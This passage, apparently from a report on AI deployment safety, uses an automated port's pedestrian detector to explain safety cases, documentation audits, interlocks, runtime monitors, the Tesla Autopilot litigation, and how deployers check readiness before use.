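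Two methods help engineers build such an argument for systems that learn. The National Academies committee cites UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products whose third edition covers trucks. The standard requires evidence and reasoning for every safety claim, and documentation of design decisions, tests and mitigation strategies. The University of York's AMLAS method covers the learned component itself in six stages: the component's role in the system, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage produces part of the argument and the evidence for it.

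A much shortened safety case for the port might look like this:

- Claim 1: In the yard as specified, the trucks injure at most one person in 100 months.
  - Claim 2: The detector misses at most ten people a month.
    - Claim 2a: It misses at most nine by day. Evidence: no misses in 3,000 test encounters, and 9,000 daylight encounters a month.
    - Claim 2b: It misses at most one at night. Evidence: 12 misses in 400 test encounters. Assumption of use: the port allows no more than 20 night encounters a month.
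  - Claim 3: The scanner stops the truck in 99 of every 100 cases where the detector misses someone. Evidence: scanner tests. Assumption of use: the port cleans the scanner every shift.
  - Claim 4: In nine out of ten of the remaining cases, the person steps clear. Evidence: the port's near-miss records.

The calculation that set the detector's target connects the claims. One miss in 1,000 leads to an injury, so ten misses a month lead to an average of 0.01 injuries a month.

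Claim 2b depends on the port keeping the gates locked. Suppose the night shift props them open because the canteen is on the other side of the lanes, and encounters return to 1,000 a month. At the upper bound, the detector then misses 57 people a month, 48 at night and nine by day, which means about one injury every 18 months. The detector has not changed and every test report is still accurate, but Claim 2b is now false and no longer supports Claim 1. The developer has no way of knowing this, but the supervisor does if someone has explained why the gates must stay locked.

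Writing the argument out also lets a reviewer challenge it. Claim 4 looks weak, because most near misses on record probably happened by day, and people may be slower to notice a truck in the dark. If only half of them step clear at night, the single night miss contributes 0.005 injuries a month instead of 0.001. The total rises to 0.014, or one injury in about 71 months, and the port fails to meet its target even with the gates locked. Bloomfield and Rushby value safety cases partly because outsiders can challenge them. A safety case also supports the decision on whether the system may operate.

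### How complete real documents are

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) is the largest audit of model cards. It used October 2022 data from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Of the site's 74,970 models, 32,111 had a card. About 74 percent of the cards had a section on training, but only 17.4 percent had one on limitations, so about 7.5 percent of all the models had a limitations section. The researchers identified sections by keyword, so they may have missed limits that developers mentioned elsewhere.

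Popular models had better cards, and 39 of the top 100 included a limitations section. About 89 percent of those sections contained disclaimers, such as "not intended for production". Such a disclaimer may protect the developer, but a deployer can't learn from it where the model fails. The evaluation sections mostly gave results for a whole test set, which can hide problems like the detector's weakness at night.

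A newer audit, *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), examined 100 cards from the same site. More than 90 percent described the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and the computing power it needs. About 60 percent described uses outside the model's scope, and only about 20 percent covered interpretability, or how people can make sense of the model's outputs. Cards may have improved since 2022, but the newer sample is small and the categories differ, so the two audits don't establish a trend.

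The public summaries of AI medical devices often omit basic information, even though a regulator reviews the devices. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that 95.5 percent of 691 devices cleared up to 2023 did not report the demographics of the patients in their studies. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that fewer than a fifth of the 168 devices authorised in 2024 disclosed complete figures for sensitivity (the share of people with the condition whom the device detects) and for specificity (the share of people without it whom the device correctly clears). Without both figures, a hospital cannot estimate how many cases the device will miss or how many false alarms the hospital will have to investigate.

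The newest of these audits, *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough* (Salih, Díaz and colleagues, 2026), collected 1,105 FDA summaries from 2021 to 2025 and looked for evidence on six principles from an international guideline. Of the 519 summaries analysed, 57.6 percent had evidence of robustness, such as tests with noisy or missing data. A third had evidence that the device worked across several sites, datasets or types of equipment, and a quarter had evidence on fairness, such as results by patient group. No summary covered all six principles, and 24.7 percent covered none of them.

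These percentages overstate how much evidence the summaries contain, because Salih and colleagues had already excluded 586 of the 1,105 for having no relevant evidence. When those are included, 714 summaries, or 65 percent, had no evidence on any principle, and only 27 percent had evidence of robustness. The researchers found no significant change over the five years in the share of analysed summaries that covered three or more principles. Evidence on fairness became more common, rising from 12.8 to 33.5 percent, while evidence on usability fell from 36.2 to 16.2 percent.

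The audits show how little a hospital can learn from public summaries when it compares devices before buying one. A thin summary doesn't prove that the device is poor or that the regulator saw no more than the public did. *Benefit-Risk Reporting* acknowledges that the summaries may omit information that manufacturers gave to the FDA. A hospital that buys a device also receives the labelling, which may be fuller.

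In some cases, the evidence may not exist. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 of the 1,357 AI devices on the FDA's list to a registered trial. Nine of those trials reported results for at least one subgroup of patients. Manufacturers would have to run the tests before better templates could help.

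### Paperwork, trade secrets and stale documents

Critics of documentation rules worry that they produce paperwork instead of safety. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, cite research on Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, where critical safety problems persisted despite formal compliance because the system encouraged people to overlook "uncomfortable knowledge". Lui and Wang (2026), in *The fairness paradox in public regulatory summaries*, suggest that AI medical devices may have a similar problem. They hypothesize, but have not yet tested, that a summary can be full of technical detail and still give outsiders little they can assess.

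Documents can also increase a product's use without improving it. When Liang and colleagues added detailed cards to 42 popular models, weekly downloads rose moderately compared with similar models that got no new card, although the models had not changed. *From assistance to autonomy*, a review of AI in heart medicine, reports that telling patients about matters such as regulatory approval and device performance raised their trust in AI cardiac devices by 14 to 19 percent. That is welcome if the device deserves the trust, but a polished label could also raise trust in a device that doesn't deserve it.

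Kierans and colleagues reply that the rules should require different contents, such as a record of the risks an organisation accepted and why. They also argue that aviation's strict documentation rules have helped innovation by reducing uncertainty about liability. Aviation is an imperfect test, since its documents come with audits, trained crews and a regulator that can ground aircraft. None of these sources measures whether better documents alone prevent accidents. The more modest case for the port's entry is that it leads to locked gates, and an inspector can check that they are locked.

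The complaint that documentation takes too much effort is weaker, at least for the writing itself. The new cards in the study by Liang and colleagues averaged about 600 words and took 40 minutes each. Most of the work behind the port's entry is in the 400 test encounters, which the port needs whether or not anyone writes them up.

Developers also have trade secrets to protect, and a detailed list of weaknesses could help an attacker, but a limitation entry doesn't have to reveal how a model works. The port needs to know that the detector misses 3 percent of people below 50 lux, and it can act on that without seeing the training images or the code. The University of Michigan measured the failures of Epic's sepsis model even though the model was proprietary. For sensitive material, the EU's division into two documents is a reasonable compromise, since authorities can inspect the technical file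 while the deployer works from the instructions. However, the deployer has to trust that somebody competent has read the file. Keeping the failure rates themselves secret is harder to justify, because the deployer cannot plan around a limit it doesn't know about.

Documents also become outdated. If the developer releases a new version of the detector or the port replaces its floodlights, the 3 percent may no longer apply. Digital documents are easier to correct than printed ones. Heuer-James and Schmeling (2023) explain in *New Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* that manufacturers may supply instructions digitally under the regulation if users can download them throughout the machine's lifetime. But a file can stay available for 20 years without anyone revising it. In the Hugging Face audit, the share of cards with a limitations section was falling.

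An expiry rule is more dependable than a general promise to keep documents current. The port's entry lists version 4.2 of the detector and the test conditions, so the safety manager can tell when the entry no longer applies. If the developer installs version 4.3 or the port changes the lights, the entry lapses and the trucks stay parked at night until somebody repeats the test.

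## Making the system stop at its documented limits

The port's night entry works only while the supervisor keeps the gates locked, and one propped gate defeats it. For limits like this, engineers can make the machine apply the restriction itself. Geofences and interlocks do this when a simple sensor can measure the condition. When the condition is harder to measure, engineers add runtime monitors, which check during operation whether the system should rely on the model's output. Either way, the system also needs a fallback for when it can't rely on the model.

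### Geofences and interlocks

A geofence is a boundary on a digital map. The machine compares its position with the boundary and won't operate on the wrong side. An interlock blocks an action until some condition holds. For example, a microwave oven won't start until its door is closed.

The port's entry is easy to turn into an interlock because it already contains a number. Below 50 lux, the trucks may run only with the pedestrian gates locked. Engineers could put light sensors in the truck lanes and a switch on each gate, and then program the trucks to drive only if:

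light level ≥ 50 lux, or every gate is locked

If someone props a gate open, the trucks stop.

Most of the remaining work is handling awkward cases. A sensor directly under a floodlight may read 80 lux while the far end of the lane is at 30, so engineers should install several sensors and use the lowest reading. At dusk, passing clouds could stop and restart the fleet every few minutes. Engineers can prevent this by setting the restart level a little above the stopping level, say at 60 lux. If a sensor fails, the trucks have to treat the missing reading as darkness. A truck that loses its satellite signal between stacks of steel containers has to assume it is outside the geofence. The port must also restrict who can override the interlock, because an interlock that anyone can clear with a button is little better than a warning. The port's entry gives that power only to the safety manager.

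These checks follow fixed rules, so engineers can verify them by ordinary methods. That advantage disappears if a check depends on a learned component. For example, the National Academies' freeway system might use satellite positioning to confirm its location but computer vision to detect fog. If the vision model fails to detect the fog, the car keeps driving outside its domain.

### Tesla Autopilot

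Tesla stated a limit on the use of Autopilot but left drivers to apply it. Autopilot steers a car within its lane and keeps its distance from the car ahead, while the driver supervises. In the owner's manual for the 2019 Model S, Tesla said that the steering function was only for highways and limited-access roads, with a fully attentive driver, but drivers could also switch it on on other roads.

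The problem goes back at least to May 2016, when Joshua Brown died near Williston, Florida, after his Tesla Model S, with Autopilot on, drove into a lorry crossing the highway. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US accidents but cannot impose rules, recommended that carmakers add safeguards restricting such systems to the conditions they were designed for. It also asked for better ways to detect whether drivers are paying attention. Six carmakers received the recommendations. Tesla did not respond, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), a pre-trial ruling in a later lawsuit. Tesla contends that NHTSA, the road safety regulator, later rejected the recommendations.

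The lawsuit concerned a crash in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019. George McGee was driving on Card Sound Road, an undivided two-lane road that pedestrians often use. Autopilot was on and capped the car's speed at 45 miles per hour on roads of this type, but McGee pressed the accelerator and went up to 62. Then he dropped his phone and reached for it. The car's software detected a stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but gave no audible alert and did not brake. Autopilot shut itself off 1.65 seconds before the collision. At 62 miles per hour, that left about 46 metres, too little for a driver to react and stop. The car pushed the Tahoe into two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

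Tesla had an interlock for inattention, which disabled Autopilot when a driver ignored enough warnings and received a "strikeout". But according to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, the driver could clear the strikeout by shifting into park and back into drive. McGee received 23 strikeouts in the three months he owned the car, including one on his final drive. Tesla had recorded this misuse but had not significantly restricted his access.

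NHTSA eventually concluded that Autopilot's controls did too little to keep drivers attentive, while the system's strong control of the car encouraged them to trust it. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars for a software update that strengthened the alerts and the penalties for misuse but didn't confine Autopilot to the roads it was designed for. In 2024, NHTSA opened another inquiry into whether the update was adequate, citing 20 crashes since the recall. Judging from those crashes whether the update worked would also require knowing how far the updated cars had driven.

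In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67 percent responsible for the Key Largo crash and Tesla 33 percent. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $42 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. According to Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*, the main defect claims were that Tesla failed to restrict Autopilot to suitable roads and did too little to ensure that drivers paid attention. The plaintiffs also argued that Tesla had failed to warn drivers. Stempel (2025) reported in *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash* that Judge Beth Bloom had let that claim go to trial partly because drivers might find it hard to learn the risks from a manual on the car's touchscreen.

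Tesla has serious arguments. In its motion to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) argued that McGee alone caused the crash and that no car in 2019 would have stopped with the driver's foot on the accelerator. McGee accepted that driving safely was his job. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that blocking Autopilot on that road would not have prevented him from accelerating. One of them, the former NHTSA adviser Missy Cummings, acknowledged that she could not know whether he would have been using his phone in a car without Autopilot.

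Tesla also argues that enforcement could cause deaths. In a 2023 post quoted in Michigan Public's *A lawsuit against Tesla and its driver-assistance technology goes to trial* (2025), the company said its data strongly indicated that customers are "far safer" when they can choose where to use Autopilot. If so, a geofence would prevent some crashes but cause others. Testing this would require crash rates for similar drivers and cars on the same kinds of road, with and without Autopilot. The plaintiffs had also faulted Tesla because its cars did not brake automatically for hazards outside the lane. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) objects that this feature could make cars brake for phantom threats, which might cause rear-end collisions.

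Tesla is less convincing when it says that geofencing was not industry custom in 2019. General Motors had been selling a Cadillac since 2017 with Super Cruise, a system that worked only on mapped freeways and used a camera to check that the driver was watching the road. One model doesn't establish a custom, but it shows the technology was feasible. Tesla's 45 mile-per-hour cap also required the car to distinguish highways from other roads, so the car already had much of the information a geofence needs.

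A stricter lock-out might have mattered more than a geofence in this crash. Cummings said the 2023 recall remedy would "probably" have prevented it, because McGee would probably have been suspended from using Autopilot that day. A geofence would also not have helped in a fatal 2023 crash on an interstate highway in California, where a Model S on Autopilot hit a fire truck blocking a lane. Tesla settled the resulting lawsuit in September 2026, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026).

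The Key Largo verdict is still under appeal. Bloom refused to set it aside in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). In July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the federal appeals court to throw it out, as Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), listed the appeal as pending in August, and the court does not appear to have ruled by early December.

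### Three kinds of runtime monitor

A geofence can keep a machine off the wrong roads, but it can't detect sun shining into the camera. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) sort runtime monitors into three kinds in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*. They tested one of each on a model that finds the runway in camera images as an aircraft lands.

A design-domain monitor checks whether the operating conditions match those the engineers specified. In the experiment, it compared the aircraft's position and angles with a cone of permitted approaches. For example, the aircraft had to be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway and banked by no more than 10 degrees. The written domain also required clear daylight and good weather, but the dataset had no weather records, so the monitor could not check those conditions.

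A training-data monitor looks for inputs unlike the training data. The researchers measured four properties of every training image, such as brightness and the amount of edges, and noted the range for each that nearly all the images fell into. The monitor rejected any new image outside the range on any of the four. This type of monitor does not use the model's answer, so it may reject an unusual image that the model would have handled correctly.

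A model-scope monitor checks for signs that the model itself is making a mistake, including on images that seem ordinary. Each time the network correctly detected a runway in a training image, the researchers recorded the values in its last layer before the output. They grouped these values and drew a boundary, or "box", around each group. The monitor rejected a detection if its values fell outside every box.

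The researchers trained the runway detector on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways. They counted an image as an error if the model missed the runway, reported one that wasn't there or outlined it too inaccurately. By this strict standard, the model was wrong on 20.2 percent of images. The table gives every result as a percentage of all the test images.

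| Monitor | Errors rejected | Errors accepted | Correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 |
| Design-domain | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 |
| Training-data | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 |
| Model-scope | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 |

Together the monitors caught nearly half of the errors, and each found many that the others had missed. But they also rejected images that the model had been right about, and these made up 31.1 percent of the total. Dario and colleagues call this loss of availability a critical limitation and conclude that current availability is too low for deployment in safety-critical systems.

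The safety benefit is also smaller than it first appears. The three monitors together accepted 59.2 percent of the images, and the model was wrong on 17.7 percent of those (10.5/59.2), compared with 20.2 percent without monitors. The monitors caught errors on 9.7 percent of all images, while rejecting the same number at random would have caught errors on 8.2 percent. The model-scope monitor was the most selective, as 38 percent of the images it rejected were errors, compared with about 22 percent for each of the other two, barely above the model's overall error rate. This comparison somewhat understates the value of the design-domain monitor, which is meant to enforce a boundary. Engineers have no safety case for the model's output beyond that boundary, even when it is correct.

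The training-data monitor proved useful in a second experiment, in which the researchers degraded the test images with glare, fog, noise and two kinds of blur. Under the heaviest noise, the model was wrong on 81.6 percent of images, and the training-data monitor rejected every one. The model-scope monitor caught only 4.7 of those 81.6 percentage points. It relies on the model's internal values, so a disturbance that disrupts the model can disrupt the monitor too.

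However, the training-data monitor was imprecise. Under the mildest noise, it rejected 99.8 percent of images, although the model was still right about 68 percent of them. With a medium level of frosted blur, the model was wrong on 38.6 percent of images, and the monitor caught only 6 of those 38.6 percentage points. The researchers consider a high rejection rate acceptable for degraded images because such images are relatively rare in practice. That is reasonable for a faulty camera, but less so for a port where fog is common.

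More sophisticated monitors may well do better, since the researchers chose simple ones to illustrate the method. The monitors also judged each image separately. A landing system that combines many images could tolerate some rejections, as long as the monitor doesn't reject the whole sequence for the same reason.

### How many stops are false alarms

Even a much more accurate monitor will produce mostly false alarms if the condition it looks for is rare. Suppose fog or heavy rain puts the port's yard outside its domain in 2 percent of hours. A monitor catches 95 percent of those hours, but it also stops the trucks in 5 percent of good hours. In 1,000 hours, the results are:

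| | Outside the domain | Inside the domain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trucks stopped | 19 | 49 | 68 |
| Trucks running | 1 | 931 | 932 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

About 72 percent of the stopped hours are false alarms (49/68), and trucks run outside the domain undetected in 0.1 percent of all hours. The monitor is still useful because it cuts the time that trucks run in bad conditions from 20 hours to one. But the port loses 49 hours of good conditions, and staff may start looking for ways around an alarm that is wrong seven times out of ten.

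The port can adjust the monitor's threshold, but a setting that stops fewer good hours will usually miss more bad ones. The National Academies advise choosing a setting that catches essentially all departures from the domain at an acceptable rate of false alarms. The acceptable rate depends on what the port loses by stopping. To keep false alarms to half of the stopped hours while still catching 95 percent of the bad hours, the monitor could stop no more than 1.9 percent of good hours (19/980).

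The undetected hours also have to go into the safety case. In a yard that runs around the clock, 0.1 percent of the time is about 43 minutes a month, enough for around ten encounters between trucks and people. At the 5 percent miss rate that the rain tests could not rule out, those encounters would produce half a miss a month. The port has already allotted all ten of the misses it tolerates, so it would have to offset the extra misses by cutting its limit on night encounters from 20 a month to ten.

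### When stopping creates a hazard

False alarms disrupt work less if the first response is milder than a full stop. The National Academies suggest that a vehicle unable to identify an object 100 metres ahead should slow down and move closer, which may let the camera recognise it. At night, the vehicle could also turn up its headlights. If the object is unfamiliar and looks capable of moving, the vehicle should leave a very wide margin. The port could slow its trucks to 15 kilometres an hour when the monitor first raises an alarm, and stop them only if the alarm persists. The trucks would then spend most of the 49 good hours moving slowly instead of standing idle.

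Some machines, such as aircraft in flight, cannot simply stop. If an aircraft's landing system rejects its camera images, the aircraft needs another source of guidance, a pilot who can take over, or enough height and fuel to climb away and try again. Handing control to a person works only if that person has time to understand the situation, and the last 1.65 seconds on Card Sound Road were too short for that.

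A fallback that is safe for one vehicle can also cause trouble when many vehicles use it at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Many driverless taxis run by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, stopped at or near the dark junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service that evening. The company later explained that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and that they had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes asked remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. The power cut produced so many requests that a backlog formed, and some cars waited in the road for an answer.

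Waymo said it had introduced these checks out of caution when its operations were smaller. A short wait for confirmation is sensible for a single car at a broken light. During a power cut, though, stationary cars can block buses and fire engines when a city needs them most. Waymo then gave its cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively. This should reduce the blockages, but it also means relying more on the cars' own decisions at dark junctions.

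The port's interlock has a similar weakness. If the floodlights fail while a gate is open, every truck stops where it is, perhaps across the lane that an ambulance would use. Suppose the port has 30 trucks and one remote operator, who needs a minute to check each truck's surroundings and move it. On a normal night, each truck needs help once an hour, and the operator is busy half the time. When all 30 need help at once, the last truck waits half an hour. The port could mark bays away from the emergency route and let the trucks drive to them at walking pace, using their laser scanners to detect people. It should then rehearse the floodlight failure with the whole fleet, because a test with one truck would not produce a queue.

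## Checking that the deployer is ready before use begins

Interlocks and monitors take over some of the night shift's duties, but staff still have to clean the laser scanners, count night encounters and refuse to reopen the lanes when a ship is running late. Suppose a second port, about as busy as the first, buys the same trucks. It receives the first port's limitation entries and a safety case adapted to its own yard, but its staff took no part in the testing. Before the trucks carry any containers, the second port needs to check whether the detector works in its yard and whether its staff can work within the detector's limits.

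### Turning "understanding" into something testable

A manager's signature on a form saying "I have read and understood the limitations" is weak evidence that the manager understands them. The IET guidance notes that a system of this kind is often a machine and its user together, which is a reason to test the user too.

For people who work around the trucks, understanding means being able to predict when the detector will fail. The port could show each supervisor and remote operator 20 photographs of the yard, ten of scenes where the detector is documented as reliable and ten where it is documented as unreliable, and ask which are which. Someone who guesses will get 16 or more right only about 0.6 percent of the time. But the total score counts all mistakes equally, and trusting the detector to see a lasher under a trailer could get the lasher killed, while calling a well-lit lane unsafe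 wastes a few minutes. The port should therefore fail anyone who marks the trailer scene as reliable, whatever their total score.

Managers need to know which assumptions of use in the safety case depend on them, such as gates being kept locked and scanners kept clean. For each assumption, an assessor can ask who is doing the job tonight, how the manager would find out if it hadn't been done, and what would happen then. Naming the cleaning contractor doesn't answer the first question if the contractor isn't working that night.

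A knowledge test doesn't measure how staff behave. A night shift might score 20 out of 20 and still prop the gates open to reach the canteen. The assessor would learn more from an unannounced visit during the meal break.

### The steps before first use

The port can arrange its checks so that the cheapest come first.

| Step | What the second port does | A reason to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Document review | Compares its yard with the conditions in the limitation entries and the safety case | The entries describe a different version of the detector |
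| Acceptance test | Stages 300 encounters, using dummies wherever a miss could hurt someone | The detector misses someone and nobody can explain why |
| Staff training | Shows staff recorded failures and rehearses the response | Operators overlook staged failures |
| Trial running | Has drivers operate the trucks while the detector only records | The detector misses more people than the documents led the port to expect |
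| Sign-off | Has a named manager accept the conditions of use | Nobody is responsible for one of the assumptions |

Buyers often settle for less. The National Academies observe that in lower-risk sectors, a demonstration or a testimonial commonly counts as enough evidence.

### What 300 encounters can show

Suppose the detector misses nobody in the 300 staged encounters. If its true miss rate in the new yard were 3 percent, the chance of this result would be 0.97³⁰⁰, or about 1 in 9,000, so the port can rule out a miss rate that high with near certainty. If the true rate were 0.3 percent, the chance would be 0.997³⁰⁰, or about 41 percent.

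| True miss rate | Chance of passing the test | Expected misses in 10,000 monthly encounters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% | 10 |
| 0.3% | 41% | 30 |
| 1% | 5% | 100 |
| 3% | 0.01% | 300 |

A detector that misses 0.3 percent of people, three times the port's target of 0.1 percent, passes the test about 40 percent of the time. A detector that exactly meets the target misses at least one person in 26 percent of tests, so a single miss should lead to an investigation and more testing before anyone rejects the truck.

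The mix of encounters also matters. If only 30 of the 300 take place at night, a detector that misses 3 percent of people at night has a 40 percent chance of completing those 30 without a miss. With 100 night encounters, that chance falls to 5 percent.

The test catches only large failures, but a new site is quite likely to cause those. An installer might mount the cameras a few degrees too high, or the dockers might wear dark green overalls that were rare in the detector's training data. At three minutes per encounter, the test takes 15 hours, which is a short time to spend finding a fault that could otherwise cause hundreds of misses a month.

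A trial run can find smaller problems. The detector runs in the truck and records what it detects, but a person drives. A yard with 9,000 daylight encounters a month has 3,000 in ten days, as many as the first port's daylight test. Misses are hard to count because the detector keeps no record of people it didn't detect. Staff have to review the video, perhaps starting with the moments when the driver braked or the laser scanner picked something up. People may also behave differently around a truck with a driver, for example by waiting for a nod before they cross.

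Hospitals can run a trial in the same way, by recording a model's alerts without showing them to staff and later comparing the alerts with what happened to the patients. Hiding the alerts also keeps them from influencing diagnoses, which may have happened in the evaluation of Epic's second sepsis model.

### Training people for errors they rarely see

A silent trial can't show how staff will behave once they see the detector's output. The port's remote operator handles about 240 requests in an eight-hour shift. If one request in ten involves a person near the truck and the detector misses 0.1 percent of people, the operator will encounter a miss about once every 42 shifts, or roughly every two months. After weeks of correct results, most people would stop checking carefully.

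The evidence that explanations help users catch an AI's errors is weak. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave 457 US clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were right 73 percent of the time. A deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When they also saw which parts of the chest X-ray had influenced the model, their accuracy still fell by 9.1 points. The difference between the two declines could be due to chance.

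Training has a mixed record. Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000), in *Automation Bias and Errors*, tested people working alone and in pairs with automated aids. Warning them during training about over-reliance reduced the errors they made by following bad advice, but not the errors they made by overlooking a problem that the automation had failed to report. Working in pairs reduced neither kind. This is discouraging for the port, because a missed pedestrian is a problem that the automation fails to report.

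Changing the order of work looks more promising. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested designs that interrupted people's habit of accepting the AI's answer, for example by making them decide before they saw it. These designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, although participants liked them least. The port could ask its operator to mark any people on the plain camera image before the detector's results appear. If this lengthens each check from 60 to 75 seconds, the operator will be busy for 62 percent of a normal night instead of half of it. The port could also mix recorded misses into the operator's queue, so that the operator sees failures every shift.

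All three experiments used artificial tasks, and people may take more care when a mistake could kill a colleague. Even so, the port shouldn't count on the operator to catch most of the detector's misses. The National Academies note that doctors commonly use medical imaging models for advice while remaining responsible for the patient. They consider this arrangement generally inconsistent with safety-critical practice, in which engineers are expected to show before deployment that a system is safe without human intervention.

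### How many hospitals test their models

Local testing has wide support on paper. *Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems*, a review of governance frameworks, found that most treat validation or evaluation as a core component, and several call for it before deployment.

Hospitals are less consistent about such checks. Paige Nong and colleagues analysed answers from 2,425 acute-care hospitals to the American Hospital Association's 2023 survey. According to Healthcare Dive, 65 percent of the hospitals used predictive models. Of the hospitals that used them, 61 percent had tested the models for accuracy on their own data, and 44 percent had tested them for bias.

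These figures appear to count only hospitals that had tested most or all of their models. Including those that had tested just a few raises the 2023 figures to about 80 percent for accuracy and 73 percent for bias. Under the stricter count, testing rose to 71 percent for accuracy and 57 percent for bias by 2024.

In Nong's analysis, hospitals with high operating margins and those in a larger system were more likely to test locally. In 2024, 76 percent of the system hospitals that used predictive models had tested most or all of them for accuracy, compared with 41 percent of independent hospitals. For bias, the figures were 62 and 31 percent. Hospitals that build their own models also test more often. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* quotes the researchers as saying that this is because building and testing require similar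 expertise. Testing is therefore least common at hospitals that buy all their models from a supplier, where nobody on the staff knows how the models were built.

The surveys probably overstate somewhat how much hospitals evaluate their models. Only about half of the hospitals contacted in 2024 responded, and those that test their models may have been more willing to respond. The survey asked what share of its models a hospital had evaluated, but a check of 50 records and a study of 20,000 would both count as evaluations. In the same year, 15 percent of hospitals using predictive models answered "don't know" about accuracy and 21 percent about bias, even though the survey was meant for the person who knew most about the hospital's information technology.

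The problem is also changing as hospitals adopt generative AI. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that 69 percent of hospitals used predictive AI in 2025 and 77 percent used generative AI, most often to write up notes from recorded consultations. Small, remote "critical access" hospitals were 8 percentage points less likely than others to use predictive AI, after adjusting for other differences, but there was no clear gap for generative AI. The study measured only adoption, so it doesn't show whether testing has kept up. Testing generative AI may well be harder, because a hospital can compare a sepsis score with what happened to the patient, while a written summary can go wrong in many ways.

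### Signing off and tying down the supplier

The last step before use is for a named person to accept the conditions. *From scanner to scalpel*, a paper on AI in radiology and neurosurgery, describes a gap between authorising a product and a clinic being ready to use it. When something goes wrong, responsibility may be spread among clinicians, institutions, vendors and developers. Signing off helps only if the person signing can refuse. At the port, the safety manager should sign rather than the terminal manager, who is accountable for truck delays. The statement should be specific enough to be proved false, such as "I accept detector version 4.2 in lanes 1 to 6, with the gates locked below 50 lux."

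Many hospitals may not be ready. HIT Consultant reports that only 29 percent had implemented and enforced AI policies on matters such as model inventories and sign-offs. The figure comes from Black Book, a market research firm, and is at best a rough guide.

The port's contract should require the developer to share its test results broken down by condition and let the port run the detector on its own images. A signature also loses its value if the developer can change the model the next day, so the contract should require notice of every new version. If the port needs two days to repeat the acceptance test and ten for a trial run, it should ask for at least two weeks' notice and the right to keep the old version in the meantime.

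Hospitals have similar complaints about their suppliers. In its *AHA Response to HHS RFI on AI in Health Care* (2026), a letter to the US health department, the American Hospital Association says developers may treat parts of an algorithm as proprietary, which makes it hard for hospitals to spot flaws or differences between the training data and their own patients. Black Book advises hospitals to write audit rights into their contracts. A single port or rural hospital may lack the bargaining power to get these rights, but a group of buyers might have enough.

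### When the supplier restricts the use

Contracts can also limit what the buyer does with a model. In 2026, such limits led to a court fight between Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and the US Department of Defense. Anthropic would not let the department use its models for mass domestic surveillance or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive objected to the surveillance mainly on civil liberties grounds and to the weapons partly because he considered the most advanced models "simply not reliable enough". He wrote that the department would contract only with companies that accepted "any lawful use".

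In March, the department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which shut it out of military contracts. Anthropic sued. In August, a federal judge in San Francisco struck down a parallel designation made under a different law, finding that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and that the designation was unlawful retaliation (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). In September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two to one (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), Morse expected the full court to grant one.

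Each side has a point that applies well beyond weapons. A supplier sees its model fail across many customers, so it may know of limits that no single buyer has discovered. But Amodei's statement gives no failure rates or test conditions, so a buyer can't check the claim or tell what improvement would satisfy the company. The appeals court's majority was concerned about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail, which is the same hazard as a fleet of trucks stopping across an ambulance route.

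A contract can deal with much of this in advance by stating each prohibited use in measurable terms, ruling out a remote shutdown while the system is operating, and setting a notice period for ending the service. Amodei did offer to help with a smooth transition to another provider. These terms wouldn't have settled the dispute, which was about whether a supplier may set such limits for a government at all.

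### Prior review and the small deployer

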